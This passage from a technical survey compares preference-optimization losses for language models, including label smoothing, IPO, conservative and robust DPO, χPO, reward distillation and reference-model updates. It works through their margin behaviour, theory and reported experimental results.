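### Label smoothing

A normal label gives the recorded winner a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this to 1 − ε and gives the loser ε, a small number that the developer picks in advance. (Iterative data smoothing, by contrast, keeps changing the labels during the run.) If ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) is the ordinary loss, the smoothed loss of a pair is

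(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

The two sides are equal because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Smoothing therefore adds a constant cost of ε for every unit of margin. The slope of the smoothed loss is ε − σ(−m), which is zero at

m = log((1 − ε) / ε)

At this margin, the model gives the recorded winner a probability of exactly 1 − ε.

| Smoothing rate ε | Best margin | Gap h at β = 0.1 | Change in the odds at β = 0.1 |
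|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 nats | 9 × 10^19 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29 nats | 6 × 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 nats | 3.5 × 10^9 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 8.5 nats | 4,800 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 nats | 58 |

With β = 0.1, smoothing at ε = 0.1 still lets the odds between winner and loser change by a factor of 3.5 billion, or about 22 nats. In the bag-of-words example, a gap of 20 nats was enough for the policy to write "A A A" 98% of the time, so this amount of smoothing would not have prevented the failure. In a short run that ends with margins of 1 or 2, training never reaches the margin that minimizes the loss, and smoothing mainly weakens the gradient, for example from 0.5 to 0.4 at the start.

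Smoothing guarantees a finite fit. It has the same effect as adding a reversed copy of every label with weight ε, so every arrow in the comparison graph lies on a two-step cycle. The data then overlap in Albert and Anderson's sense, whatever the original labels were.

Smoothing also erases differences in preference strength. If the model can fit every pair separately, all pairs with a single label end up at the same margin. With ε = 0.1, the model predicts 90% both for a pair on which 99% of people would prefer the winner and for one on which 51% would. Smoothing also distorts predictions for pairs with enough labels to reveal the true split. If people split 80 to 20 on a pair, the smoothed target is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

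### Smoothing in reward models

Wang and colleagues tested label smoothing on reward models based on Llama 2 7B, measuring the strength of each preference by its average margin across their ten earlier models. On the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, smoothing kept the training loss from approaching zero and clearly improved performance on validation data. The smoothed loss cannot go below 0.33 at ε = 0.1, so only the validation improvement is evidence that smoothing helped.

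Smoothing made almost no difference on pairs with average margins near zero, as expected, since the penalty εm is small when m is near zero. On the weakest tenth of pairs, where most labels looked wrong, smoothing and reversing the labels each reduced the damage.

Reversing suspect labels, however, can make a model confident sooner. After the researchers reversed the labels of the weakest tenth of the data, the model's predicted probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the original data. Correcting labels makes a dataset easier to separate, so it can speed up the margin growth that smoothing is meant to stop.

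They also tried an adaptive margin, which requires a larger reward difference for stronger preferences. The printed formula subtracts the required margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so they presumably meant −log σ(m − μ), with μ the estimated strength. By itself, this loss has no finite minimizer. With smoothing, the best margin becomes μ + log((1 − ε)/ε), which is finite and increases with strength. That may be why the combination worked particularly well on the strongest pairs, while the adaptive margin alone helped only slightly.

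For the full dataset, the researchers smoothed only the pairs with negative average margins and used adaptive margins for all pairs. The resulting model performed more steadily across three validation sets than a model with standard training. The standard model did better on the original human labels, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to noise. But they had kept the validation pairs out of training, and a model cannot predict purely random mistakes in labels it has not seen. The standard model may have learned systematic tendencies of the human judges that GPT-4, which labeled the second validation set and helped to select the third, does not share.

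### IPO's squared loss

Azar and colleagues obtained a finite target by changing the reward. IPO replaces the log-odds of preference, which can be infinite, with the average probability that a response y beats a response drawn from the data distribution μ. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the formula for the best policy gives a gap between two responses of

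h = (P(y beats μ) − P(y′ beats μ)) / τ

which can never exceed 1/τ.

Developers do not know these average probabilities, but they can replace the difference by the outcome of a single comparison, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. When the two responses are independent draws from μ, this substitution changes the expected squared error only by a constant. Each recorded pair enters once in each order, so its loss is

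½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant

The target for every pair is therefore a gap of 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1. If the winners come from a strong model and the losers from a weak one, the two responses are not independent draws from one distribution. The target remains finite, but the derivation no longer shows that minimizing the loss produces the intended policy.

Pairs that share responses cannot all reach the target. In the three-action experiment, which orders the actions a, b, c, a gap of x between neighbors means a gap of 2x between a and c. For a target T, the total loss is 2(x − T)² + (2x − T)². It is lowest at x = 2T/3, so the gap between neighbors is two thirds of the target and the gap between a and c is four thirds. The average win probabilities give the same answer. If an action compared with itself counts as half a win, a beats a random action with probability 5/6,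 b with 1/2 and c with 1/6, so neighbors differ by 1/3 and the gap is 1/(3τ). With a uniform reference model, the best policy chooses a 96% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 45% of the time at τ = 1.

DPO with smoothed labels behaves similarly. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this method to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who named it conservative DPO and related it to IPO. For a separately fitted pair, the two losses have the same target gap when

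τ = β / (2 log((1 − ε)/ε))

Conservative DPO with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 has the same target as IPO with τ = 0.023. If β stays at 0.1, ε must be 0.38 to match IPO's 5-nat target at τ = 0.1.

Even with the same target, IPO and conservative DPO weight errors differently. The slope of IPO's loss grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a pair that is far off, perhaps because its label is wrong, can produce a very large gradient. In conservative DPO, the gradient weight never exceeds 1 − ε when the margin is below the target, or ε when it is above. For the ordering of a, b and c with ε = 0.1, the margins between neighboring actions are 1.63 under conservative DPO, or 74% of the target, compared with 67% under IPO.

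Published values of β for IPO are hard to compare because definitions differ. Some papers set the target at 1/(2β) and others at 1/β. An older version of the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, describes β as the reciprocal of the gap, with each response's log-probability averaged over its tokens. Under that description, β = 0.1 means a target of 10 nats per token, or 2,500 nats for two responses of 250 tokens. A short run would not come near this target, so the squared loss would hardly limit the policy.

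### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that conservative DPO introduces a bias. They assume that each recorded label is the true label, reversed with a known probability ε below one half, and they propose the loss

((1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − km, where k = ε / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO adds a cost for large margins, while robust DPO subtracts one. The reason is that the random reversals cancel on average. A correct label contributes ℓ(m) − km with probability 1 − ε, and a reversed one contributes ℓ(−m) + km with probability ε. Their average is

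ℓ(m) + εm − (1 − 2ε)km = ℓ(m)

which is the loss on the true label.

With many labels per pair, this correction recovers the true preference rate. Suppose 80% of people prefer a response but 10% of the labels are reversed, so 74% of the labels favor it. Ordinary DPO fits 74%, robust DPO recovers 80%, and conservative DPO fits 69%, which is even further from the true rate.

With one label per pair, the correction makes separation worse. On separable data, every margin can grow at once, and as they grow, the term −km takes the loss to minus infinity. The gradient weight is σ(−m) + k, which never falls below k. At ε = 0.1, k is 0.125, so a pair at a margin of 10 has about 2,750 times the gradient weight it would have in ordinary DPO.

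| Margin m | Training time ct, ordinary DPO | Training time ct, robust DPO with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 152 | 24 |
| 10 | 22,035 | 64 |

After that, each further unit of margin takes about 8 units of training time, so the margin grows linearly instead of logarithmically. The direction of the weights also changes, because pairs with large margins keep their influence. With the earlier feature differences (1, 0) and (3, 1), the weights turn away from the max-margin direction, (1, 0), and towards the sum of the differences, (4, 1).

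The loss also varies widely around the correct average. At a margin of 10 with ε = 0.1, a correct label has a loss of −1.25 and a reversed one has a loss of 11.25. These average out to almost zero if the model cannot tell which labels are reversed. A model that memorizes individual labels can instead give every recorded winner a margin of 10 and get a loss of −1.25 on every label, including the reversed ones.

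Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of robust DPO shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Their theorem rules out unbounded margins by assuming that the parameter vector has length at most a constant B and that every score the network assigns to a response is at most a constant α₀ in absolute value. The error bound contains a factor of 1/γ, where γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest margin these limits allow. If that margin is 10, 1/γ is about 22,000. The bound also needs more pairs than parameters, so it is of little use for a language model with billions of parameters, where separation is most likely.

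The names are easy to confuse because some later papers print the conservative formula under the robust name. The conservative loss has a plus sign before ε ℓ(−m), and the robust loss has a minus sign. The two methods also share the `label_smoothing` setting in TRL. On Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page, this setting is the flip rate for the "robust" loss, while the older documentation used it for conservative DPO. Raising `label_smoothing` under the robust loss therefore makes the margins grow faster.

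### Robust and conservative DPO under noise

Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses on a task with a known reward. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs labeled by a sentiment classifier, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The classifier then scored the trained policies' reviews.

| Loss | Mean reward after 200 steps | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
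|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO clearly handled this noise best, but the task suits it unusually well. The true labels are unanimous, so the ideal margin is infinite, and the score does not penalize a policy for moving far from its reference model. Training lasted only 1.6 epochs, which left little opportunity to memorize reversed labels.

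Conservative DPO had the opposite problem. After the reversals, the data showed a 60% preference for the better review. Smoothing at ε = 0.4 reduces this to 52%, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.08. Conservative DPO's poor result shows that smoothing at the true noise rate can remove nearly all of the signal.

The same researchers also trained reward models on the noisy labels and then optimized policies against them with reinforcement learning. Here smoothing raised the mean reward from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. A policy optimizer can keep using small reward differences if they have the right sign, whereas in conservative DPO a small margin directly limits how far the policy moves.

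Their second task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data without added noise. With Llama 2 7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved on the reference model's win rate by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. They chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO and used the same value for conservative DPO, which might have done better with a different one.

Later methods try to avoid a single noise rate for all pairs. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct. *ROPO* (2024) instead combines the DPO loss with a multiple of σ(−m), which flattens out when a pair is badly misranked, so the added term contributes little gradient for the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. But increasing any finite margin still lowers the combined loss, so ROPO doesn't solve the problem of separation.

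### Soft labels for individual pairs

If developers know roughly how strongly people prefer each winner, they can smooth each pair by a different amount, which preserves differences in preference strength that a single smoothing rate erases. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) studies this using labels p between 0.5 and 1, taken from the probabilities that the language model PaLM 2-L gave to each choice. With these labels, the gradient weight in conservative DPO becomes p − σ(m), so a pair's gradient is zero when the predicted probability σ(m) equals p.

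The paper argues that matching p is the wrong goal when p is close to 0.5, because training then forces two equally good responses towards their original odds. Its alternative multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 inside the ordinary loss:

−log σ((2p − 1)m)

A pair has no influence at p = 0.5 and nearly its full influence at p = 0.95. The paper applies the same idea to IPO by weighting each pair's squared error by (2p − 1)². The table shows the best gap for a separately fitted pair when β (τ for IPO) is 0.1.

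| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite |
| Conservative DPO with soft labels | 4.1 nats | 29 nats |
| Geometric DPO | infinite | infinite |
| IPO | 5 nats | 5 nats |
| IPO with soft labels | 1 nat | 4.5 nats |
| Geometric IPO | 5 nats | 5 nats |

Geometric DPO therefore slows training on uncertain pairs without giving them a finite target. It multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, which is the same as reducing β for that pair, and a smaller β eventually allows a larger gap. At β = 0.3, the single-pair equation with c = 1 gives a gap of 6.9 nats for p = 0.95 and 1.5 nats for p = 0.55 at a training time of 100. By 10,000, the gaps are 24 and 69 nats, so the method depends on stopping before the less certain preference moves the policy further than the more certain one.

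It did well in short runs. In the experiments, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L judged responses from a fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS against those from PaLM 2-L. The table gives win rates on Anthropic's Helpful data and on Plasma Plan, a set of everyday planning tasks with many uncertain labels.

| Method | Helpful | Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 86.2% | 83.2% |
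| Conservative DPO with soft labels | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Geometric DPO | 88.9% | 85.5% |
| IPO | 91.1% | 56.2% |
| IPO with soft labels | 90.2% | 55.2% |
| Geometric IPO | 92.6% | 58.7% |

The squared losses were best on one dataset and far behind on the other. Soft labels made a much smaller difference within either family. On Plasma Plan, IPO barely improved on the initial model, perhaps because its settings kept the policy too close to the reference. The judge was also based on PaLM 2-L, which supplied the labels, so these results measure how well each method's outputs matched that model's preferences.

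Conservative DPO was the best of the three DPO variants at predicting preferences on average, but the worst at generating responses. Ordinary DPO classified 94.0% of pairs correctly when they came from the same sources as the training data, but only 61.6% when they included responses from GPT-4. The paper attributes conservative DPO's mixed results to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 actions, conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action had a low reward because low-reward actions were common in the data.

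A simpler explanation for the toy result is that accurate rewards with a fairly strong KL penalty should keep the policy near the data, while ordinary DPO moves it further away by exaggerating the rewards. Reducing β would also move the conservative policy towards better actions, without making its preference probabilities wrong. A finite target sets the margin m, but the developer still has to decide how much that margin should change the policy.

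*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a loss equivalent to DPO plus a penalty on confident predictions where the preference signal is weak. It reports better robustness to noise than existing DPO variants.

### Loss shape as regularization

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as versions of one method. Each applies a function f to the margin m = βh, and the choice of f determines what happens when the margin becomes large.

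| Loss | f(m) | Beyond m = 1 | Best gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | keeps falling | infinite |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | keeps falling | infinite |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^m)² | keeps falling | infinite |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | zero | 10 nats or more |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | zero | 10 nats or more |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | rises | exactly 10 nats |

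The hinge loss has infinitely many minimizers on separable data, since any weights that give every pair a margin of at least 1 make the loss zero. Support vector machines find the separating boundary with the largest margin because they also minimize the length of the weights. Tang and colleagues write that the hinge loss finds this boundary, but plain gradient descent on the hinge loss alone can stop elsewhere. With feature differences (1, 0) and (3, 1), gradient flow from zero stops at about (1, 0.08), while the shortest solution is (1, 0). The hinge loss does not reduce a pair's margin when training on other pairs pushes it above 1.

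Early in training, the smooth losses are more alike than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues approximate each one around the reference model:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h²

The linear term raises the winner relative to the loser, and the squared term penalizes any change in their odds. For the logistic loss, f′(0) is −1/2 and f″(0) is 1/4, so the approximation has its minimum at h = 2/β, compared with 1/β for the squared loss in the table. DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the β near its starting point. DPO's unlimited margins make a real difference only beyond a margin of 2. The approximation gives a gradient weight of 0.25 at a margin of 1, where the true weight is 0.27, and zero at a margin of 2, where the true weight is 0.12.

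The squared term also differs from the KL penalty in RLHF because it applies only to responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that its gradient would match that of KL(π, π_ref) if the responses were sampled from the current policy. In their summarization runs, the two measures rose together while the policy stayed near its reference, with KL going from about 0.3 to 32 nats as the squared term went from 0.03 to 3. With a small β, this relationship no longer held. A finite target on training pairs therefore controls the rest of the policy only indirectly. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that preferred responses can lose probability under IPO too.

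### How much the choice of loss matters after tuning

In the broadest comparison, Tang and colleagues trained summarization policies with all six losses in the table and a wide range of β, for 20,000 steps each, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to evaluate checkpoints. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as KL increased. The peaks were about equally high and occurred at similar values of KL.

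The squared and truncated quadratic losses performed best at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the approximation near the reference model gives only a factor of 2 between the logistic and squared losses. In a second test, in which a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, all six losses performed similarly, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

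Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss on a summarization task. They attribute this to curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes. The squared loss has the same curvature at every margin m, while the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at m = 0, 0.0066 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10. At large margins, a tiny excess in logistic loss can therefore correspond to a large error in the policy.

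The argument identifies a real weakness of the logistic loss, but it doesn't prove that IPO produces better policies. Agarwal and colleagues measure each policy's distance from an ideal policy that depends on the loss, so the two bounds refer to different ideal policies. They also assume that all log-probabilities lie within a fixed range, which rules out infinite gaps. They describe their experiment as small, and the sweep by Tang and colleagues is stronger evidence about what happens when developers tune β separately for each loss.

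Label noise does not clearly change this conclusion. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyze training that stops after a finite number of steps, and their results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC together. The main exception is the movie-review experiment, where robust DPO had a large advantage, but 40% of the labels were randomly reversed and the researchers knew the noise rate.

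## Penalties and reference changes added to DPO

Setting a finite target for the gap between the winning and losing responses does not determine which other responses gain or lose probability. Several methods try to control more of the policy by adding a term to the DPO loss, taking targets from a separate reward model, or updating the reference model during training. Only some of these changes give the loss a finite minimum on separable data.

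### A likelihood term on the winners

The simplest addition is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner, with a weight α:

−log σ(m) − α log π(winner)

This rules out solutions that give the winners very low probability. In an earlier example, a policy with probabilities of 0.001 for the winner, 0 for the loser and 0.999 for an unseen response had zero DPO loss. The new term adds 6.9α to that policy's loss, but would add only 0.001α if the winner had a probability of 0.999.

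The losers still go to zero. Suppose that each response has its own parameter θ and a probability proportional to exp(θ). The derivative of the loss with respect to the loser's parameter is

βσ(−m) + α π(loser)

Both terms are positive at any finite θ, so lowering the loser's parameter always lowers the loss. The likelihood term adds to this effect, because raising the winner's share leaves less for the other responses. The log-ratio gap h therefore has no finite limit for any α and β. If no response appears in more than one pair, the policy for a prompt splits all its probability evenly among the winners in the limit, regardless of the reference model.

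Extending the likelihood term to the losers changes this. In their pessimistic DPO, Fisch and colleagues add γ · KL(π_ref, π), which equals a constant minus γ times the average of log π over the reference model's responses. This keeps the losers' probabilities above zero. When they estimate the penalty from the winners and losers in the data and hold the winner's probability fixed, the best margin is

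m = log(β/γ − 1), for γ below β

With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the margin is 2.2 and the gap is 22 nats, the same as with label smoothing at ε = 0.1.

A likelihood term doesn't guarantee a good policy, even when it averages over the reference model's responses. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) construct a problem with two prompts, four responses and two candidate reward functions. With probability at least 6%, the n training pairs contain neither of the responses that would distinguish the candidates. The objective then gives the two resulting policies the same value, and picking the wrong one reduces the reward by at least 1/16 of its range if β is small. If β is larger, the loss of reward can still shrink as slowly as 1/log n.

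Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that this argument changes the parameters of responses that never appear in the data, which gradient descent would not do here. The objection is reasonable when each response has its own parameters, but not for language models, which share parameters across responses.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose a different change, χPO, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Let z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β log z, and χPO replaces it with β(z + log z):

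−log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] )

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the winner and loser, and the clip restricts the difference to the range [−2R_max, 2R_max], where R_max is an upper limit on the true reward.

The new expression comes from the same derivation as DPO. If the penalty is β times the average of some function f(z) over the reference model's responses, the best policy satisfies r = β f′(z) plus a constant for each prompt. The KL penalty has f(z) = z log z, whose derivative is log z + 1. The chi-squared divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)², whose derivative is z − 1. The derivatives sum to z + log z. The KL term is needed because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, where this formula no longer holds.

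The earlier flawed response, which the reference model produces once in 1,000 samples, gets 1 unit too much reward. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces it 96% of the time under the KL penalty, but 0.9% of the time under the combined penalty. In general, the largest ratio under the combined penalty grows like R_max/β instead of exp(R_max/β).

The change does much less to limit decreases. When z is close to zero, z + log z is almost the same as log z, so χPO behaves like DPO when the losing response's probability collapses. Without the clip, the loss still approaches zero as that probability does, so it has no finite minimizer. Clipping makes the loss flat once the margin reaches 2R_max. Finite minimizers then exist, but policies with much larger margins also minimize the loss, as with the hinge loss.

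Even the smallest sufficient change can be large. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the loser's log-probability must fall by 19 nats if the winner's stays the same, whereas the winner's needs to rise by only 2.9 nats if the loser's stays the same. Policies that give the winner almost no probability can also reach the flat part of the loss, provided that the loser's probability falls far enough.

### What the χPO guarantee covers

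The main theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns the average true reward of the trained policy, and it assumes bounded margins instead of proving them. It requires Bradley-Terry preferences between responses sampled from the reference model, and a set of candidate policies that includes the best one under the combined penalty. Every candidate must also keep the margin between any two responses below a constant V_max. With a suitable β, the policy's average reward then falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most about

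V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where n is the number of pairs, N is the number of candidate policies and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*/π_ref over the responses that π* generates. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one half has C = 2, while one that always gives a one-in-a-million response has C = 1,000,000.

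χPO's guarantee depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy, whereas DPO's depends on the largest C among all candidate policies, so one poorly covered candidate can make DPO's guarantee useless. But the χPO theorem does not rule out a margin at the allowed limit on every pair with a single label. Its bound also includes the factor exp(2R_max), which is about 22,000 at R_max = 5, so the bound is of little use for datasets of ordinary size.

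In the experiment, Pythia models with 1 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared their summaries of 512 posts with the dataset's own.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

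χPO clearly tolerates long runs and small values of β better. Its advantage after one pass at the standard β of 0.05 is within the noise, and it still deteriorated over four passes at that β. The researchers also tuned two extra parameters of the link function for χPO, while DPO had no equivalent, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

### When the responses come from other models

Preference datasets often contain responses from models other than the reference, which breaks an assumption of the χPO theorem. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can hurt performance even if margins stay small. In their example with three responses, the log-odds between any two never exceed 1 nat, which rules out diverging gaps as the cause of failure. The data cover the best response well but contain only one comparison with a poor response, which the poor response wins by chance. With probability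 of about 10% or more, DPO, IPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) then lose more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

Adding a likelihood term on the winning responses can help here. The POWER loss includes one and finds the best policy in this example, because the good response wins many more comparisons than the poor one. The term does not help in the opposite case, where the initial model already favors the best response but that response loses its only comparison by chance. DPO then fails with or without the term, as do IPO and χPO.

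They also compared the methods on two datasets, HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs and UltraFeedback with about 61,000. For each, they used either the existing responses or new ones sampled from the initial model, a version of Llama 3 8B. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
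|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| IPO | 20.1% | 43.0% | 10.6% | 36.6% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO matched or slightly beat DPO when the responses came from the initial model, and did much worse when they did not. This is the pattern its theory would predict, although the two setups also started from different initial models. The likelihood term brought no consistent gain.

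POWER-DL combines POWER with labels that change during training. For a pair whose labels all agree, the label moves towards the model's current prediction, as in iterative data smoothing, so the margin stops growing at a finite value. But POWER without these changing labels already scored 29.6%, 43.5%, 23.7% and 46.9%. The finite margin therefore explains only part of POWER-DL's lead, and other differences, such as dividing each response's log-probability by its length, probably matter more.

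### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model but avoid reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model r on the preference data and then fit the policy's implicit rewards to its scores, using a squared loss for each pair of responses:

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh)²

Here h is the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. The target gap is the difference in scores divided by β, and the pair needs no preference label. If the pairs cover every possible response, the minimizer is provably also the best RLHF policy for that reward.

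Distillation's targets are differences between scores, so they always add up. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 2 higher than C, the target for A against C is 3. A flexible enough policy can therefore match all the targets at once, which is an advantage over IPO, where every pair has the same target.

Fisch and colleagues argue that distilling any reward model with finite scores into the policy avoids DPO's degenerate solutions. This is true of the distillation step. But if the preference data are separable, the reward model's margins keep growing as long as it is trained without regularization, so its scores are finite only because its developers stopped training or regularized it. As in RLHF, developers can at least rescale the scores before they affect the policy.

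A finite gap also doesn't keep the winner likely, so Fisch and colleagues add the same KL(π_ref, π) penalty as in pessimistic DPO. They also propose using several reward models and choosing the policy with the best worst-case result:

maximize over π: the minimum over i of [ average of r_i under π − average of r_i under π_ref − β · KL(π, π_ref) ]

They state that the solution is one of the best policies for the individual reward models, the one with the smallest KL(π_ref, π). This cannot hold for every finite set of reward models. Suppose one model scores response A 1 unit above B, another scores B 1 unit above A, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Staying at the reference has a worst case of zero. The best policy for either reward model has a negative worst case, because it lowers the expected score under the other. The claim needs a further condition, such as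 requiring the set to contain all weighted averages of its members. Huang and colleagues raise the same issue about DPO with a likelihood term, which rests on a similar argument.

The training loss is still usable without this theorem. For each batch, it fits the policy to the reward model closest to the policy's current implicit rewards and adds the KL penalty.

### Distillation on biased and unbiased data

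To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues built summarization datasets with a known length bias. They relabeled all the pairs using a reward model trained on human preferences and treated its labels as the true preferences. They then selected 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time; in the full data, it won 61% of the time. They initialized all policies and reward models from PaLM 2-XS.

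Distillation beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time. This was the harder case because the true judge tended to favor long summaries. Here, an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. Distilling a single reward model worked best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. Pessimistic DPO, which has a finite optimum but no separate reward model, showed no benefit over the distillation methods, so a finite optimum alone does not explain their success.

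The researchers also had to know which bias to correct, because they trained the ensemble's members on subsets with different length biases. When the policy's data favored short summaries, the closest reward model was often one trained to favor long ones. An ensemble made of different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

On Anthropic's Helpful data, without any added bias, the improvement over DPO was small. With a Gemini model as judge, the ensemble method beat the initial model in 65.8% of comparisons, while single-model distillation beat it in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, and single-model distillation won and lost equally often.

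The summarization experiments do not show that distillation needs a lightly trained reward model. Each single reward model trained for 3,000 steps with batches of 64, which is about 6.4 passes over its 30,000 pairs, when one pass is usual. The experiments then tested values of β from 0.01 to 100, which could compensate for inflated scores.

### Updating the reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, change the reference model during training. A hard update replaces it with the current policy after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves its weights towards the policy's at every step:

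reference weights ← α · policy weights + (1 − α) · reference weights

The motivation for updating the reference is that the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss both vanish as margins grow, so training may be unable to reverse a fall in the winners' probabilities once it has started. A hard update sets every log-ratio gap and margin to zero and restores the gradient weight to 0.5. In a small example averaged over 100 runs, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while both kinds of update made such sequences less likely.

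Updating the reference limits how far the policy moves from the latest reference but allows more total drift from the original one. For a single pair, the gap from the original reference is the sum of the gaps that form between updates. With β = 0.1, a squared gradient length of 1 and a total training time of 10,000, the earlier single-pair equation gives the following gaps.

| Hard updates | Gap from the original reference |
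|---|---|
| None | 46 nats |
| Every 1,000 units of training time | 218 nats |
| Every 100 units | 443 nats |

Regularly updating the reference makes the gap grow linearly instead of logarithmically. Even IPO then loses its finite optimum, because each new reference lets the gap grow by another full target.

Soft updates have a similar effect. At α = 0.6, the reference trails a steadily moving policy by only about two thirds of a step. Margins relative to the reference stay near zero, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly keep a weight of almost one half.

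A policy that drifts further can still give better answers. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B base model, Gorbatovski and colleagues raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.2% for DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. For IPO, the rate rose from 14.4% to 29.5% with soft updates and 28.1% with hard ones. Results with Pythia models were less consistent. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarization.

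They also found that policies with updated references scored higher than DPO's at large KL divergences from the original model, and reached their best scores at larger divergences than DPO did. This supports their view that distance from the original model is not harmful in itself, but it gives no reason to expect the updates to keep a policy close to that model.

### Adapting β to each pair

Other methods keep the reference model but vary β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes β-DPO, which uses a larger β for batches with larger margins, and proposes ε-DPO, which chooses β separately for each pair.

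It estimates how the policy would look with a slightly different β by combining the current policy's token scores f with those of the reference model:

- Smaller β, β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε) f_policy − ε f_ref
- Larger β, β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε) f_policy + ε f_ref

If the winner's log-odds against the loser rise steadily as β gets smaller, the pair uses the smaller β. If they rise as β gets larger, it uses the larger one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

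For single-token responses, using the smaller β adds εh to the current log-odds, and using the larger β subtracts εh. The rule therefore lowers β when h is positive and raises it when h is negative. The calculation is more complicated for longer responses, but Lee and colleagues also observed that pairs assigned a larger β had smaller margins on average.

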